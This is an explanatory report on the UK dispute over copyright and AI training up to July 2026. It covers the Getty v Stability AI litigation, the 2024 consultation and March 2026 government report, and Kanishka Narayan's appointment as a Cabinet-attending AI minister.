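# AI copyright policy and the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister, July 2026

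## What is the dispute over AI and copyright, and who handled it before July 2026?

Copyright gives the maker of a creative work, or whoever has acquired the right, control over who may copy it. Companies that build generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, music or video on request) copy millions of these works to train their models. The dispute is over whether they need permission and whether they must pay. Rights holders, such as authors, photographers, publishers and record labels, mostly want developers to get licences. Many developers want a rule that would let them train without asking.

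From September 2025, one junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, handled the dispute in the UK. He was responsible for both AI policy and the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency that looks after copyright policy. On 20 July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave Narayan a seat at Cabinet meetings as AI minister and abolished the department where Narayan had held both jobs.

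### What training copies

An author in the UK gets copyright automatically on writing a work down, without having to register it. For a novel, the right lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Copyright protects the author's particular expression but leaves facts, ideas and styles free for anyone to use, so a person can read a hundred detective stories and then write one. AI developers argue that a model picks up patterns much as a reader does. Rights holders reply that training a model involves copying the works first, which a reader does not have to do.

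A London case that Getty Images, the American picture library, brought against Stability AI, the English company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, revealed in some detail what a developer copies and when. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) explained that developers gather a dataset by crawling the web and scraping images with their captions. Stability accepted in its defence that copies of every image in the dataset were stored in Amazon's cloud before training began, and that the graphics processors then made temporary copies in their own memory at each round of training.

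The model is a set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, software compresses an image and adds noise to it, and the network predicts what noise was added. A standard procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions, using a small batch of images at a time. The images are no longer needed after training. When a user types a request, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a matching picture is left. Models that write text learn mainly by predicting the next word, but their developers also have to copy the text first.

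It is harder to say whether the weights contain anything that counts as a copy. Smith accepted evidence from one of the technical experts, Professor Brox, that a dataset used in the training took up around 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion fitted into a 3.44-gigabyte file. The dataset was about 64,000 times larger than the file, so the file cannot hold all the pictures. But the experts agreed that the model can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data. Engineers call this memorisation, and they think it happens mainly when the same picture appears many times in the training data.

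### The rule, and the exception for research

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament dated 22 October 2025, Narayan said that anyone who copies protected material in the UK infringes copyright unless they have a licence or an exception applies.

Under section 17 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the main UK copyright statute, copying includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means and making copies that last only a moment. Saving a novel to a disk is copying, and loading it into a processor's memory appears to be as well.

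An exception is a use that Parliament lets people make without permission, such as quoting from a book in a review. The UK has a list of exceptions, each with its own conditions. It does not have the American doctrine of fair use, which lets a judge decide whether a use that no legislator foresaw is fair. Complete Music Update noted in *Judgement in Getty’s UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap* that the UK also has no explicit exception for commercial text and data mining, the legal term for copying works so that a computer can analyse them.

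In 2014, Parliament added section 29A to the Act, creating an exception for research. A person who already has lawful access to a work, for instance through a library subscription, may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research and the copy carries an acknowledgement where practicable. A contract term that tries to prevent this is unenforceable. A researcher who passes the copy to somebody else, or uses it for anything other than the research, infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed.

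A company that trains a model to sell fails the "sole purpose" condition. The University of Sheffield advises its researchers in *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* that the exception excludes any mining for direct or indirect profit. The law firm Bristows called the exception "very narrowly circumscribed" in *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) and thought it put the UK at a disadvantage to some other countries. A company cannot avoid the condition by having a university collect the books, because the university may not hand them over. It is less clear whether a university may train a model under section 29A, keep the books and give away the model. The ban on transfer applies to the copy, so the answer depends on whether a trained model counts as a copy, which was the deciding question in the Getty case.

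### One novel, two servers

A company that wants to sell subscriptions to a chatbot might download a novel onto a server in Manchester and train the chatbot on it there, without a licence from the novel's living author.

On these facts the novelist has a strong case. The company has stored the whole book electronically in the UK without a licence, and section 29A does not help a business. Among its remaining arguments, the company might cite section 28A of the Act, which allows temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no independent economic significance. That could conceivably cover the fleeting copies in the processor's memory, but it is a poor fit for a file kept on a disk for months so that the company can train on it again. The novelist's bigger problem may be finding out that the book was used, because UK law does not oblige developers to publish a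 list of what they trained on. Rights holders are therefore campaigning for this disclosure, known in the policy debate as input transparency.

Getty's case did not test all this in the end, although it had looked likely to. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its photographs without consent and trained Stable Diffusion on them. It claimed that the training infringed its copyright, that some of the model's output did too, and that Stability had infringed its rights in the database of photographs. The trial ran through June 2025, and Getty dropped all three claims shortly before closing submissions. It had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK. Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the offending images, so Getty already had most of what a court order on output would have given it, and the database claim depended on the other two.

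At a further hearing on 16 December 2025, Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, dismissed the abandoned claims. She wanted the order to record that Getty had pursued them as far as closing submissions and then dropped them, so that nobody, in the UK or elsewhere, could later suggest that the court had ruled on them. The novelist complaining about the Manchester server can therefore point to clear words in the statute, but cannot use the Getty case to show how they apply to AI training.

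If the company made the copy on a server in Virginia instead, it would not infringe UK copyright, because the Act restricts copying only within the United Kingdom. The novelist could sue in the United States, where the company would plead fair use. Tobitt reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (2025) that Getty's parallel US case against Stability continued after the London judgment. In the London case, Getty had kept one copyright claim alive, which concerned bringing a model trained abroad to Britain and offering it to customers.

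The claim rested on secondary infringement. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Act, a person infringes copyright by importing an "infringing copy" into the UK other than for private use, or by dealing in one in the course of business, if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. Under section 27(3), an imported article also counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, as with pirated paperbacks printed abroad. Getty argued that this covered the weights of Stable Diffusion, because making them had involved copying its photographs, that copying would have been unlawful in Britain, and people in Britain had downloaded the weights. Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of its photographs, which it argued the section did not require.

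The first of Stability's two main answers was that an "article" has to be a physical thing, which a file of numbers on the internet is not. Smith rejected this. Parliament had used the broad phrase "any medium" for electronic storage in 1988, when that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, and she thought the Act's purpose of protecting copyright owners required the words to cover cloud storage too. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a law firm's summary, she also found that downloads in the UK counted as importation, and that Stability would have had the necessary knowledge if the model had been an infringing copy.

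Stability won the case on its second answer, that a model which had never held a copy of a work could not be an infringing copy of it. In a passage reproduced by the law firm Wiggin (2025), Smith accepted that exposure to Getty's works had altered the weights during training, but found that the weights did "not store any of those Copyright Works" by the end of the process. She called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived". Wilkins, in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (2025), described the judgment as the first by a UK court on generative AI and copyright.

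The point is more finely balanced than her language suggests. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), the High Court had to decide whether a memory chip was an infringing copy when it held pirated data for only a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie held that it was, for as long as the data was there. That helps Stability, since on the agreed facts the weights never held any photographs. But Laddie also said that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made", and that it need not remain a copy afterwards. Getty can build on that, because if the manner of making is what counts, a model that a developer could not have made without copying begins to look like something the section was meant to cover. However, the plain word "copy" is awkward to apply to an object that resembles none of the originals.

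Smith accepted that lawyers could reasonably disagree with her ruling. At the December hearing she gave Getty permission to appeal on every ground it had put forward, because the question was new and could affect software well beyond AI. She refused Stability permission to appeal against her trade mark findings, which had gone partly in Getty's favour because Getty and iStock watermarks appeared in some generated pictures. The appeal came to court in 2026, when the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty would ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable. Smith's reading of "infringing copy" stands unless the appeal judges disagree with her.

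The server's location in Virginia makes a large difference for the novelist. Under the High Court's reading of the Act, a company that copies the book abroad can bring the trained model to Britain without infringing copyright, as long as the model does not contain the book. If Getty wins on appeal, importing the model could infringe, and Smith's judgment already contains most of the other findings a claimant would need.

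Some questions would stay open either way. Getty offered no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its photographs. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, a lawyers' commentary, inferred that a developer could still be liable if a claimant showed that a model stored or reproduced protected works. A novelist who could get whole chapters out of the chatbot would be arguing a different case from Getty's. The novelist might also have a claim over the chapters themselves, as copies that appear on a screen in Britain, but Getty dropped its claim over outputs before the court could rule on it. Getty's argument also depended on people in the UK downloading the model's weights. Many AI companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet. If those servers are all abroad, it is hard to see what anyone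 has imported, so even a complete victory for Getty might not affect the services that most people use.

Smith acknowledged that a court could settle little of this. She thought the balance between the creative and AI industries was of "very real societal importance", but that her task was to decide the "diminished" case in front of her. Wider questions were for ministers and Parliament.

### The departments and the minister

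Two government departments worked on AI and copyright. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in 2023, was responsible for AI policy and, as the IPO's parent department, for copyright law. The culture department (DCMS) was responsible for the creative industries, including music, film and publishing, and argued their case within government, but it was not in charge of copyright law. In December 2024, the two departments and the IPO launched a public consultation on copyright and AI, which led to the government's report of March 2026.

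In October 2025, a question about the effect of copyright protection on the creative industries was answered by DSIT rather than the culture department. Narayan, a DSIT minister, described expert working groups set up that July, with members from the creative, media and AI sectors, and a promise to convene another group of parliamentarians. DSIT's responsibilities were in tension, since it was meant to make the most of AI but was also responsible for the copyright law that many AI companies wanted to loosen.

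The IPO grants patents and registers trade marks and designs. The UK has no copyright register, so the IPO's copyright work is mostly policy. It advises ministers, runs consultations and prepares changes to the law. The courts, not the IPO, decide whether an AI company has infringed copyright, as Getty's case shows.

The Copyright Tribunal is a separate and much smaller body. According to its *About us* page, it settles disputes over commercial licences and does not hear infringement cases. The disputes are usually between a business that wants to use copyright material and a collective management organisation, which licenses works on behalf of many rights holders and shares out the royalties. Typically the two sides disagree about the terms, or the organisation has refused a licence. In a presentation titled *The Copyright Tribunal*, Keck (2021), one of its deputy chairmen, explained that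 the Tribunal can set both the terms and the payment under a collective licensing scheme. The Tribunal is independent of the IPO, although the IPO provides its administrative support and employs its secretary. The Lord Chancellor appoints the chairman and two deputies.

None of that has much to do with AI while developers train without licences. If collective licensing for training became common, the Tribunal might have to decide what a fair price was, at least where a scheme fell within its powers, which Keck warned have to be checked case by case. The Tribunal's page still lists the Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy as the minister who appoints its lay members, although the government broke up that department in 2023.

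Narayan, the MP for Vale of Glamorgan since July 2024, joined DSIT on 7 September 2025. The IPO announced on 23 September, in *New minister appointed with responsibility for intellectual property* (2025), that he would be its minister. The government's page for the post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, listed six responsibilities in January 2026: AI opportunities, the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models), the IPO, semiconductors, "Tech for Growth" and online safety. Copyright was not listed separately, but he was responsible for it through the IPO, along with patents, trade marks and designs.

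A parliamentary under-secretary is the lowest of the three main ministerial ranks. Narayan could answer for copyright in Parliament and deal with the IPO from week to week, but the Secretary of State would have had to consider any decision to change the law on AI training. Because the subject divided two departments, the decision would probably have gone above the Secretary of State as well.

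## What had the government decided about AI and copyright by July 2026?

By July 2026 the government had given up its plan to let AI developers train on copyright works unless the rights holder objected, but had not chosen a replacement. The law on training had not changed since the debate began. Ministers had promised more consultation, a review and new working groups, some due that summer and others with no date.

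### The 2024 consultation

The consultation opened on 17 December 2024 and ran for ten weeks. The two departments and the IPO had three aims. They wanted rights holders to be able to control the use of their works in AI and seek payment for it, developers to be able to train lawfully and easily on large amounts of online material, and developers to be more open about what they had used. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement to Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, repeated these aims a year later. The first two are hard to reconcile because having to ask for permission makes material harder to use.

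The government set out four options. It could leave the law unchanged. It could strengthen copyright by requiring developers to get a licence in every case and disclose what they trained on. It could introduce a broad text and data mining exception, letting anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for analysis, including commercial AI training, without permission or payment. (An earlier government had proposed such an exception in 2022 and then abandoned it.) The fourth option, which the government preferred, was to introduce the exception but let rights holders opt out.

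The consultation drew 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online survey and 1,410 by email, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government had promised that a person would read every response without help from AI, and the IPO assigned about eighty officials to the job. In December 2025 ministers published the preferences of online survey respondents. The March 2026 figures added the preferences that officials found in the emails.

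| Option | Online survey only | Survey and emails |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| Broad exception, no opt-out | 0.5% | very low, no figure given |

Anyone could respond, most replies came from creators and creative businesses, and more than 3,000 followed campaigners' templates, so these shares do not measure public opinion. Most technology companies that replied wanted one of the two exceptions, but only 3% of all respondents supported the government's preferred option, and some of the AI companies it was meant to help opposed it.

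### How the opt-out would have worked

The proposal was modelled on Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. Under a British version, a company would have needed lawful access to a novel's text before training a chatbot on it in the UK. A chapter the novelist had posted on a public website would have qualified, as would text the company could read through a subscription. Rights holders thought a pirated copy clearly would not.

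The company would then have had to check whether the novelist had reserved the right to data mining in machine-readable form. If so, the company would have needed a licence, as it does now. Otherwise, it could have copied the chapter and trained a commercial product on it without asking or paying. The exception covered only the making of copies, so a chatbot that reproduced the chapter for customers could still have infringed copyright. Developers would also have had to publish information about their training data, roughly on the EU's model.

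Checking for opt-outs would have been the difficult part. The most common way to opt out is a small text file called robots.txt. It tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which parts of a website they may visit. Obeying it is voluntary. It also covers only the website it is on, so the novelist could protect a personal site but not a copy of the chapter on somebody else's. Rights holders can instead put an opt-out inside the file of a picture or an e-book, but social media platforms often strip out such information when people upload files. A central register could list the work itself, so that the opt-out applied wherever copies appeared. The European Commission was studying one, but somebody would have to build and run it.

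The government had also left some legal questions open. Alina Trapova of University College London asked in her response whether an opt-out could take effect after a company had mined the work, and whether one organisation could opt out on behalf of many rights holders. Rights holders wanted an opt-out to cover every copy and every developer, while developers wanted to obey only the signals their crawlers found when collecting the material. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, feared that it would otherwise have to check for new opt-outs before each training run, remove the works and train again.

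### Why both sides disliked it

Many creators objected in principle. UK Music, which represents the music industry, argued that copyright rests on permission and that the law should never assume consent. Others objected to the work involved. An illustrator whose pictures appear on clients' websites, in online shops and on social media would have to reserve the rights to each copy, then watch for companies that ignored the reservation. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group, called this "impossible" for people with large volumes of work. Newspaper publishers added that some crawlers already disguised themselves as human readers to get past blocks.

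Several large AI developers disliked the plan for the opposite reason. They thought engineers could make opting out easy, and that so many rights holders would then opt out that the exception would have little effect. A developer in Britain would again have to negotiate licences, while its competitors in the United States continued without them.

The two objections relied on conflicting forecasts. Creators expected few works to be opted out because the process was too hard, in which case the plan would work much like the broad exception. Developers expected too many to be opted out once the process was easy, in which case the plan would change little. The government accepted in its March report that it could not tell which was more likely, so it could not predict the effect of its preferred policy.

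The plan did have supporters. The IP Federation, which represents innovative companies, wanted it "without delay". Google backed a modified version with a separate exception for research. The technology trade body techUK said some of its members saw the plan as the minimum needed to stay competitive. Many supporters saw it as a compromise that would at least bring Britain into line with the EU.

### The case for an exception

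Developers who wanted an exception argued that training a model is like reading. Google told the consultation that generative models are not databases and that they store "learned relationships" between pieces of text. Rights holders dispute this, and models have in some cases memorised their training material, which counts against Google's claim.

Developers also argued that licensing does not work at the scale of the internet. A large model needs billions of items, many with no reliable record of who owns them, and a single web page can hold text, photographs and music belonging to different people. The developer would have to find each owner and agree a price, even though any one item may add very little to the model. If developers had to license everything, the negotiations could cost more than creators received in fees.

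Large companies can avoid the problem by training abroad. They told the government that they usually trained their main models in the United States, where they rely on fair use. Officials knew of no frontier model, one of the most advanced, trained in a British data centre. OpenAI said that companies needed legal certainty before investing billions of pounds in infrastructure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that the broad exception would also improve AI safety, reduce bias and encourage competition. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, said that developers would train on British work regardless of UK law, and that the country would miss the economic benefit.

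The coalition's members had a more immediate interest, because British companies more often fine-tune models that somebody else has built, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised set of material. A start-up doing this in Leeds may not be able to afford to move the work to Virginia, so UK copyright law affects it more than it affects OpenAI. Researchers made a related point about uses that do not compete with creators, such as searching medical papers for possible drugs. The BioIndustry Association argued that once somebody has lawful access to information, the right to analyse it should be the same for a person and a machine.

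The evidence for the economic part of this case is mixed. According to the UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), British companies made about 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Officials thought copyright law was probably one obstacle, but energy costs and the supply of computing power may also explain the decline. In a survey, about one in three British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad. Over a quarter of those mentioned better funding or a larger market, and just over a tenth mentioned regulation of any kind. A copyright exception would remove one barrier, but other factors may matter more when companies decide where to build their models.

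### The case for licensing

Creators replied that the inputs are the product of their labour and that the outputs compete with them. A company that trains a music generator on a composer's recordings can then sell background music to the composer's customers. If the law lets the company use the recordings for free, the composer loses a possible licence fee as well as the commissions. Several rights holders described licensing under an exception as "competing with free". They argued that in the long run fewer people would invest in new work, and developers would run short of the good material their models depend on.

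They could also point to an existing licensing market. The Publishers Association reported that UK academic publishers earned £335 million from commercial text and data mining licences in 2021, before most of the well-known AI deals. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed material to AI companies or were discussing it. A deal between OpenAI and News Corp, the owner of *The Times*, was reportedly worth around £40 million a year. The Society of Authors complained that the consultation was damaging this market, since developers have less reason to buy licences while ministers are discussing whether to make them unnecessary.

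Respondents who wanted licences in all cases were mostly asking for a way to enforce their existing rights, not for new ones. In a survey by one artists' collecting society, 22% of those surveyed had identified their own work in AI training and 63% were unsure. More than 90% of consultation respondents said that developers should disclose their sources. Many also wanted Britain to apply its rules to any model on sale in the country, wherever the developer had trained it.

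Licensing has done less for individuals than for companies with large catalogues. The publisher HarperCollins reportedly offered $5,000 for each title an author agreed to include in AI training, split equally between author and publisher. Most announced deals involve news groups, picture libraries or academic publishers, and it is often unclear whether the people who made the works receive anything. Representatives of writers, illustrators and photographers complained to the UK government that AI companies were difficult to engage at all. Collective licensing might help. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying from books and magazines, was developing a scheme for generative AI with bodies representing authors and publishers. But by March 2026, no collective licence for training generative AI was available in the UK, apart from some deals by Merlin, a music licensing organisation.

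### The duties in the 2025 Act

While the consultation was open, Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Opponents of the opt-out used the bill to press for faster action. They proposed amendments to make developers disclose their training material, to extend UK copyright rules to models trained overseas, and to have the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, enforce the rules. None became law.

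Parliament put reporting duties into the Act instead. Section 135 required an economic impact assessment of all four options, covering copyright owners, AI developers and AI users, including individuals and small businesses. Section 136 required a report with proposals on five subjects: technical standards, developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement. Both had to take account of the smallest businesses, and the report also had to cover systems developed abroad. In *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a post for the intellectual property blog IPKat, Fairhurst (2026) described the report as part of a compromise over transparency. Under the Act, ministers had to publish proposals but did not have to change the law.

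The Act passed on 19 June 2025 and gave the government nine months to report to Parliament on copyright and AI, according to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026). Section 137 also required a progress statement before then, which Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, delivered on 15 December 2025. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (Kendall, 2025), the accompanying ministerial statement, contained no new policy. Kendall said there was no clear international consensus and that it was important to take the time to get it right.

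Four technical working groups, with more than 50 members between them, met between 24 November and 4 December. They covered control and technical standards, information and transparency, licensing, and wider support for creatives. Members of the transparency group generally agreed that rights holders needed useful information about training data, but could not agree on how detailed it should be. Responses to the consultation had divided on the same question.

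### What ministers decided about training

The government published its report and impact assessment on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. Kendall (2026) told Parliament that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out and that the government "no longer have a preferred option".

Uncertainty, as well as opposition, kept ministers from going ahead with the plan. Officials did not know how many works rights holders would withdraw, how much investment an exception would attract, or what American courts would decide about fair use in more than 70 reported cases. The EU's courts were still considering its own opt-out. Ministers had said from the start that they would go ahead only if they were confident that the plan would meet their aims, and by March 2026 they were not. The same uncertainties affected the alternatives, which helps to explain why ministers did not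 choose one. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observed that stakeholders on all sides wanted legal certainty, which the decision to wait did not provide.

The government also decided not to pursue the broad exception "at this time", citing creators' concerns and the unsettled position in other countries. It saw no need to narrow the existing exceptions for temporary copies and non-commercial research, because many respondents thought they were already narrow.

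Requiring licences in all cases had by far the most support, but ministers did not adopt that either. This option would mainly have added compulsory disclosure and rules for models trained abroad to existing law. The government put off a decision on disclosure and proposed leaving copyright law unchanged for foreign-trained models for now, so the High Court's ruling in the Getty case remained in place during the appeal. Ministers worried that companies would withdraw their models from Britain, or release them late, if they had to license everything they had trained on. Officials noted that Meta had kept a Llama model out of the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, but acknowledged that the EU's transparency rules had not driven leading models out of its market. The risk of withdrawal is therefore a stronger argument against requiring licences for billions of works than against requiring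 disclosure.

The government said it would gather evidence on a narrower exception for scientific research, or for public purposes such as detecting harmful material online. Such an exception might let a laboratory train a system to analyse papers it had lawfully obtained, but not let a company copy songs to build a song generator. Another idea was to let developers use any lawfully accessible work in return for a compulsory payment, as India was considering. Officials doubted that developers and creators would agree on a fair rate. Creators had defeated the 2024 version of the opt-out, but the government had not promised never to introduce a new exception.

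### Transparency, licensing and enforcement

On input transparency, the government agreed with rights holders that knowing what developers had used would help people assert their rights. But it agreed with technology companies on the method, proposing to develop voluntary best practice with industry before considering legislation. Publishers had asked for enough detail to identify individual works. Developers answered that such lists would be expensive, would often be inaccurate because ownership records are poor, and might reveal trade secrets. As a compromise, some respondents suggested that developers publish a general list of sources and give rights holders details of particular works on request.

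The government chose to watch how training-data disclosure rules worked in the EU and California rather than copy them. Since August 2025 the EU has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the main public datasets and the crawlers they used. California has required a less detailed summary since January 2026. British rights holders may benefit from these disclosures anyway, since many of the same companies operate in all three places, but a novelist will not always be able to tell from a summary whether a dataset included a particular book.

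Creative businesses and AI developers largely agreed on licensing. Neither wanted the government to set terms or prices, and the government proposed not to intervene. Creative businesses thought ministers should concentrate on making developers disclose what material they used, and that licences would then follow.

The government considered the UK's enforcement system effective and decided against creating a new regulator for AI and copyright or giving an existing one new duties. Rights holders can already bring claims worth up to £10,000 through a small claims track, without a lawyer and with little risk of paying the other side's costs. That makes a claim cheaper to bring but does not help the claimant prove that an AI developer copied the work in the UK. Getty said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single developer, and it had asked governments for stronger transparency rules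 as a result. The government promised further work on barriers to enforcement but relied on voluntary disclosure to give claimants evidence of copying.

### What ministers decided about AI outputs

The government's firmest proposal for changing the law was to remove copyright protection from works that a computer generates without a human author. Since 1988 the UK has protected these works for 50 years, with the copyright belonging to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. With a modern chatbot, that will usually be the person who typed the prompt. This protection is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a work be original, because courts now define originality by an author's own creative choices. The government found little evidence that anyone relied on the protection. Under the proposal, a writer who used AI to help edit a story would still have copyright in it.

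Most respondents supported labels on material made entirely by AI. They were less sure about labelling a photograph that a person had taken and then edited with AI, since a label might wrongly suggest that AI had made the whole picture. The government proposed to work with industry on good practice.

The consultation had asked only brief questions about digital replicas, but the government said it would consider a new personality right covering a person's voice and appearance. Copyright protects a recording of a song but not the singer's voice, so somebody who generates a new song in that voice may not infringe anything. Passing off, an older legal action against businesses that mislead customers about where goods come from, may protect a star but is less useful to a singer with no commercial reputation. Performers and the companies that represent them commercially disagreed about whether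 anyone should be able to sign away a personality right. If performers could transfer the right, it might end up with a record label or a studio, as many rights in recordings do.

### What the impact assessment could not measure

The impact assessment did not recommend an option or put a monetary value on the costs or benefits of any of them. It reported that the creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024 and the AI sector about £12 billion. Those totals overlap, because £62 billion of the creative figure came from software and computer services, which include AI developers. The assessment also cited an estimate that the use of AI across the economy could add £55–140 billion in 2030.

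That last estimate covers the gains from AI in general, and nobody knows how much of it depends on copyright law. An Office for National Statistics survey suggested that the direct effect on adoption was small, since around 1% of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. But the UK government pointed out that a small percentage of a very large gain could still be worth a lot. The government also had trouble putting a figure on licensing, because companies keep the terms of most deals private.

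The biggest unknown was what other countries would do. If American courts let developers train without licences, developers can keep training on British novels in the US whatever Parliament decides. Novelists would then lose relatively little from a British exception, and large AI companies would have little reason to move training to the UK. If American courts require licences, a British exception would attract many more developers and novelists would lose much more, because the UK would be one of the places where training was still free. Officials therefore assessed each option against both a small and a growing licensing market, and the results differed so much that they could not give a single figure.

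The government planned to collect more evidence through studies of the AI sector and of creative businesses. Any future bill on AI and copyright would need a full impact assessment of its own.

### What the government promised next

Kendall's statement and the government's report contained a programme of further work, with dates for only some of it.

| Promise in March 2026 | Date |
|---|---|
| Consultation on harms from digital replicas | Summer 2026 |
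| Taskforce on labelling AI-generated content | Interim report in autumn 2026 |
| Review of how creators can control their works online, including best practice on input transparency | None |
| Working group on licensing for independent and smaller creative organisations | None |
| Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material | Pilot platform by summer 2026 |
| Removal of copyright in wholly computer-generated works | None |
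| More evidence on copyright reform, including narrower exceptions | None |
| Discussions with MPs and peers | "Coming weeks and months" |

The government set firm dates for replicas, labels and the marketplace, where the two sides were not so far apart, but none for deciding whether developers could train on copyright works without a licence. The proposal on computer-generated works appeared in the report but not among the four priorities Kendall gave Parliament. Her plans for the AI industry were more definite and included a £500 million unit, starting in April, to build British AI companies.

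The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also held an inquiry and published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* in March 2026, shortly before the government's report. Kendall used it to support her decision to wait, telling Parliament the committee had recognised that getting this right would take time. The UK government published its formal reply, *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026), on 15 May, about two months before Burnham became prime minister.

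## What was announced in July 2026, and what did World IP Review notice?

Andy Burnham became prime minister on Monday 20 July 2026. According to his official page, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*, he had returned to Parliament only in June and had led the Labour Party for four days. Within three days his government had announced the end of the department in charge of copyright policy and given its AI minister a new job. The department's Secretary of State had also left the government.

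### From 20 to 22 July

The government published the names of new ministers on a web page, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), and kept adding to it as Burnham filled posts. The first names went up at 18:15 on 20 July. By 23:18 the list included Kanishka Narayan as Minister of State (Minister for Artificial Intelligence), with a note that he would attend Cabinet. Jonathan Reynolds had become Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, a new title. Nobody had replaced Liz Kendall, who had left the government, as Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology.

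Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported that Downing Street had confirmed DSIT would merge with the Department for Business and Trade. The business department took on much of DSIT's work and was renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), but other parts went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and to the culture department.

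Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the Lords, formally told Parliament of the changes on Tuesday 21 July in a written statement on Burnham's behalf. The Commons had already risen for the summer, but the Lords was still sitting, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026). Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that she said the changes would take practical effect that day "where possible". On Wednesday 22 July the government published a fact sheet titled *Machinery of Government changes*, which is Whitehall's term for a prime minister's decision to move work from one department to another.

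Press accounts differ on the date of the written statement. Carey's *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government loses devolution role* dates it "Tuesday (22 July)", but that Tuesday was the 21st. MLex's summary of the official statement, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), is timestamped 16:23 GMT on 21 July.

### Narayan's new post

Narayan rose one rank, from parliamentary under-secretary to minister of state, the middle of the three ministerial ranks. He also gained a place at Cabinet meetings, though not full membership. *Ministerial Appointments* says he "will attend Cabinet", as will four others, including the Attorney General. By contrast, Anneliese Midgley, the chief whip, "will be a member of Cabinet", and Bridget Phillipson, the minister for women and equalities, remains "a full member".

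He holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and BIST, and a more senior minister runs each department. Louise Haigh is Minister for the Cabinet Office. Reynolds heads BIST, and took his oath as its Secretary of State on 21 July, according to the Privy Council's record (2026).

Journalists mostly used a shorter description. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, wrote of a junior brief becoming "a cabinet seat", and Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* also called the post cabinet-level. That fairly describes who attends Cabinet, but it makes the job sound grander than it is. It can also obscure the fact that Kendall had already spoken for AI in Cabinet, as a full member with her own department, and had been responsible for copyright law as well. The change in July was that a minister whose whole job was AI would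 attend Cabinet.

Burnham may have promoted Narayan partly to reassure the technology industry. Two trade bodies, the Startup Coalition and techUK, had warned Burnham that breaking up DSIT would be "the wrong change at the wrong time", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. The newspaper said Burnham had brought Narayan into Cabinet meetings partly because the industry had confidence in him. Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, called DSIT's abolition "clearly a bad thing" but thought that if anyone in Cabinet could make up for it, Narayan could.

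For most of 21 July, the official list also had Narayan in a different department. The version published at 23:18 on 20 July placed him jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The government changed DCMS to BIST in the next version of *Ministerial Appointments*, at 22:41 on 21 July, but its update note mentioned only that it had added appointments. It is therefore unclear whether the DCMS listing was a mistake or Burnham had changed his mind.

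The difference would have mattered to rights holders, because an AI minister with half his job in DCMS would have worked alongside the officials who deal with musicians and publishers. Anyone who checked the official list during working hours that Tuesday would have thought this was the plan. Narayan's own page now lists him at BIST, appointed on 20 July.

### The World IP Review article

World IP Review, a trade publication for people who work in intellectual property (IP), published an article on 21 July headlined *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. The publication said in its opening summary that the omission of IP had prompted "fresh calls for stronger representation at the heart of government". The rest of the article is available only to subscribers.

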